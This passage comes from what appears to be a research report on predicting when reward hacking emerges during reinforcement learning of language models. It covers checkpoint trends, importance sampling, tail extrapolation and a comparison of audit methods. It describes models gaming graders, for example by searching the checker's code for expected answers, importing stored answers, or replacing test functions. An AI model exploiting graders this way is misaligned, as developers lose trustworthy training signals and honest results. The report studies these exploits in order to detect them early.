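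Four exploit types never appeared in ordinary sampling before checkpoint 25. One required the submission to search the checker's running code for the expected answers, and another required it to import a helper module where the checker had stored them. These exploits were generally more complicated than the ones that appeared early. Their estimated rate at checkpoint 25 was 0.08%, close to the measured 0.10%, but at checkpoint 44 the estimate was again about five times too low. At the earliest checkpoints, the estimates for these types were only a little lower than those for the others, so they were of little use for predicting which exploits would appear late.

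The trend in the early estimates was more useful than their values. The researchers fitted a line to the first few estimates for each exploit type and used its slope to predict whether the model would eventually exploit that type in more than 10% of attempts. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a type that emerged gets a higher score than one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.90 with the fewest checkpoints and 1.00 with slightly more. With openings from Claude, the corresponding AUCs were 0.27 and 0.52.

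EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. Exploits emerged in six of its 16 cases. Eight of the other ten cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that were not. Only the remaining two involved exploit types that the exploit-trained model failed to learn. In a real training run, all the exploits would arise from the same policy on the same mix of tasks.

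The early exploits also looked accidental. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits had none of these words in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Openings that start with an intention to cheat therefore miss how most of the early exploits happened. This agrees with Wu and Tang's runs, in which models first replaced the test function with plausible test cases and later with a printed message.

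The method also requires the policy's token probabilities, a fine-tuned copy of the model and working examples of the exploit. It can therefore track a known flaw but is unlikely to discover an unknown one. For an agent, tool outputs cancel from the ratio P/Q because their probability does not depend on which model wrote the commands, but the model's own tokens remain. If P and Q differ by a factor of two at each of 20 choices, far fewer than a long agent opening contains, the weights can vary by a factor of a million, and a few rollouts will determine the estimate.

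### Extrapolating from the highest-risk tasks

Jones and colleagues also developed a way to use a tested sample of requests to estimate how probable a behaviour would be on the worst requests in a much larger sample. A developer could apply the same method to training tasks.

The developer first estimates p on each of perhaps 1,000 tasks by running many rollouts of each, then converts every estimate into a score

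ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of tasks above a given score is close to a straight line at the top end. The developer fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it. The score ψₙ that only one task in n exceeds satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

where a and b come from the fit. Suppose that one task in 100 has an exploit probability of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 3.2%. The value of −ln p then falls by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in n. The line predicts about 7.5% for the worst task in 10,000 and 14% for the worst in 100,000. If training makes 16 rollouts of that last task, at least one will exploit it with a probability of about 92%, even though the developer never audited the task.

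Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for samples of 10,000 to 90,000, up to about 1,000 times as large. Their estimate of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The estimate was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The errors were sometimes large, because the fit depends on only ten tasks and a different sample can change the fitted line.

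Estimating p takes little compute when the behaviour is one fixed sentence, because the developer can read its probability from the model. But an agent can exploit a grader in many ways over a long rollout, so the developer has to estimate p by sampling rollouts. Running 100 rollouts on each of 1,000 tasks takes 100,000 rollouts, the same number as four of Xiaomi's training steps. The method needs at least ten tasks on which the exploit has appeared, because the score cannot be calculated from a rate of zero. It cannot forecast an exploit that the starting policy never uses.

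The forecast assumes that the policy stays fixed and that later tasks come from the same distribution as the audited ones, but training changes the policy and a curriculum changes the task distribution. In the six-step example, honest training alone could raise p by a factor of thousands, which extrapolating from the starting policy would not predict.

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probabilities during deployment as a warning sign. A developer could do something similar during training by repeating the forecast at each checkpoint, which would take another 100,000 rollouts each time.

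The forecasts can also help a developer choose which model should generate attacks. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a fixed budget should go to many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, they were correct 79% of the time.

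### Which cause of delay each method addresses

The table shows how far each method deals with the three causes of delay.

| Method | Rare sampling | Amplification | Unreached states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pilot run | Partly, through its extra rollouts | Only for exploits that start near 1%, or with many small updates | Barely, because the policy changes little |
| Hacker trained against a frozen reward model | Yes, by rewarding any exploit it finds | Yes | Not tested, since it writes single answers |
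| Audit from saved states | Yes, for the steps before the saved point | No | Yes, if the auditor saved the right state |
| Audit of later checkpoints | Partly | Shows growth so far | Yes, for states that the checkpoint can reach |
| Importance sampling | Yes, for known exploits, but early estimates are far too low | Possibly, through the trend across checkpoints | No |
| Tail extrapolation | Yes, for tasks the audit did not include | No, because it assumes a fixed policy | No |

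A developer could combine two of these methods by running a pilot with rollouts that begin from saved sandboxes. Ecoffet and colleagues did something similar to turn the routes that Go-Explore discovered into a policy. They started training near the end of each route and moved the starting point earlier as the policy improved. In the results-file example, the exploit would start at a rate of 1% in such a pilot. According to the plain growth equation, a pilot 1% as long as the full run would raise that rate to 16%, enough to be obvious in a small sample of rollouts.
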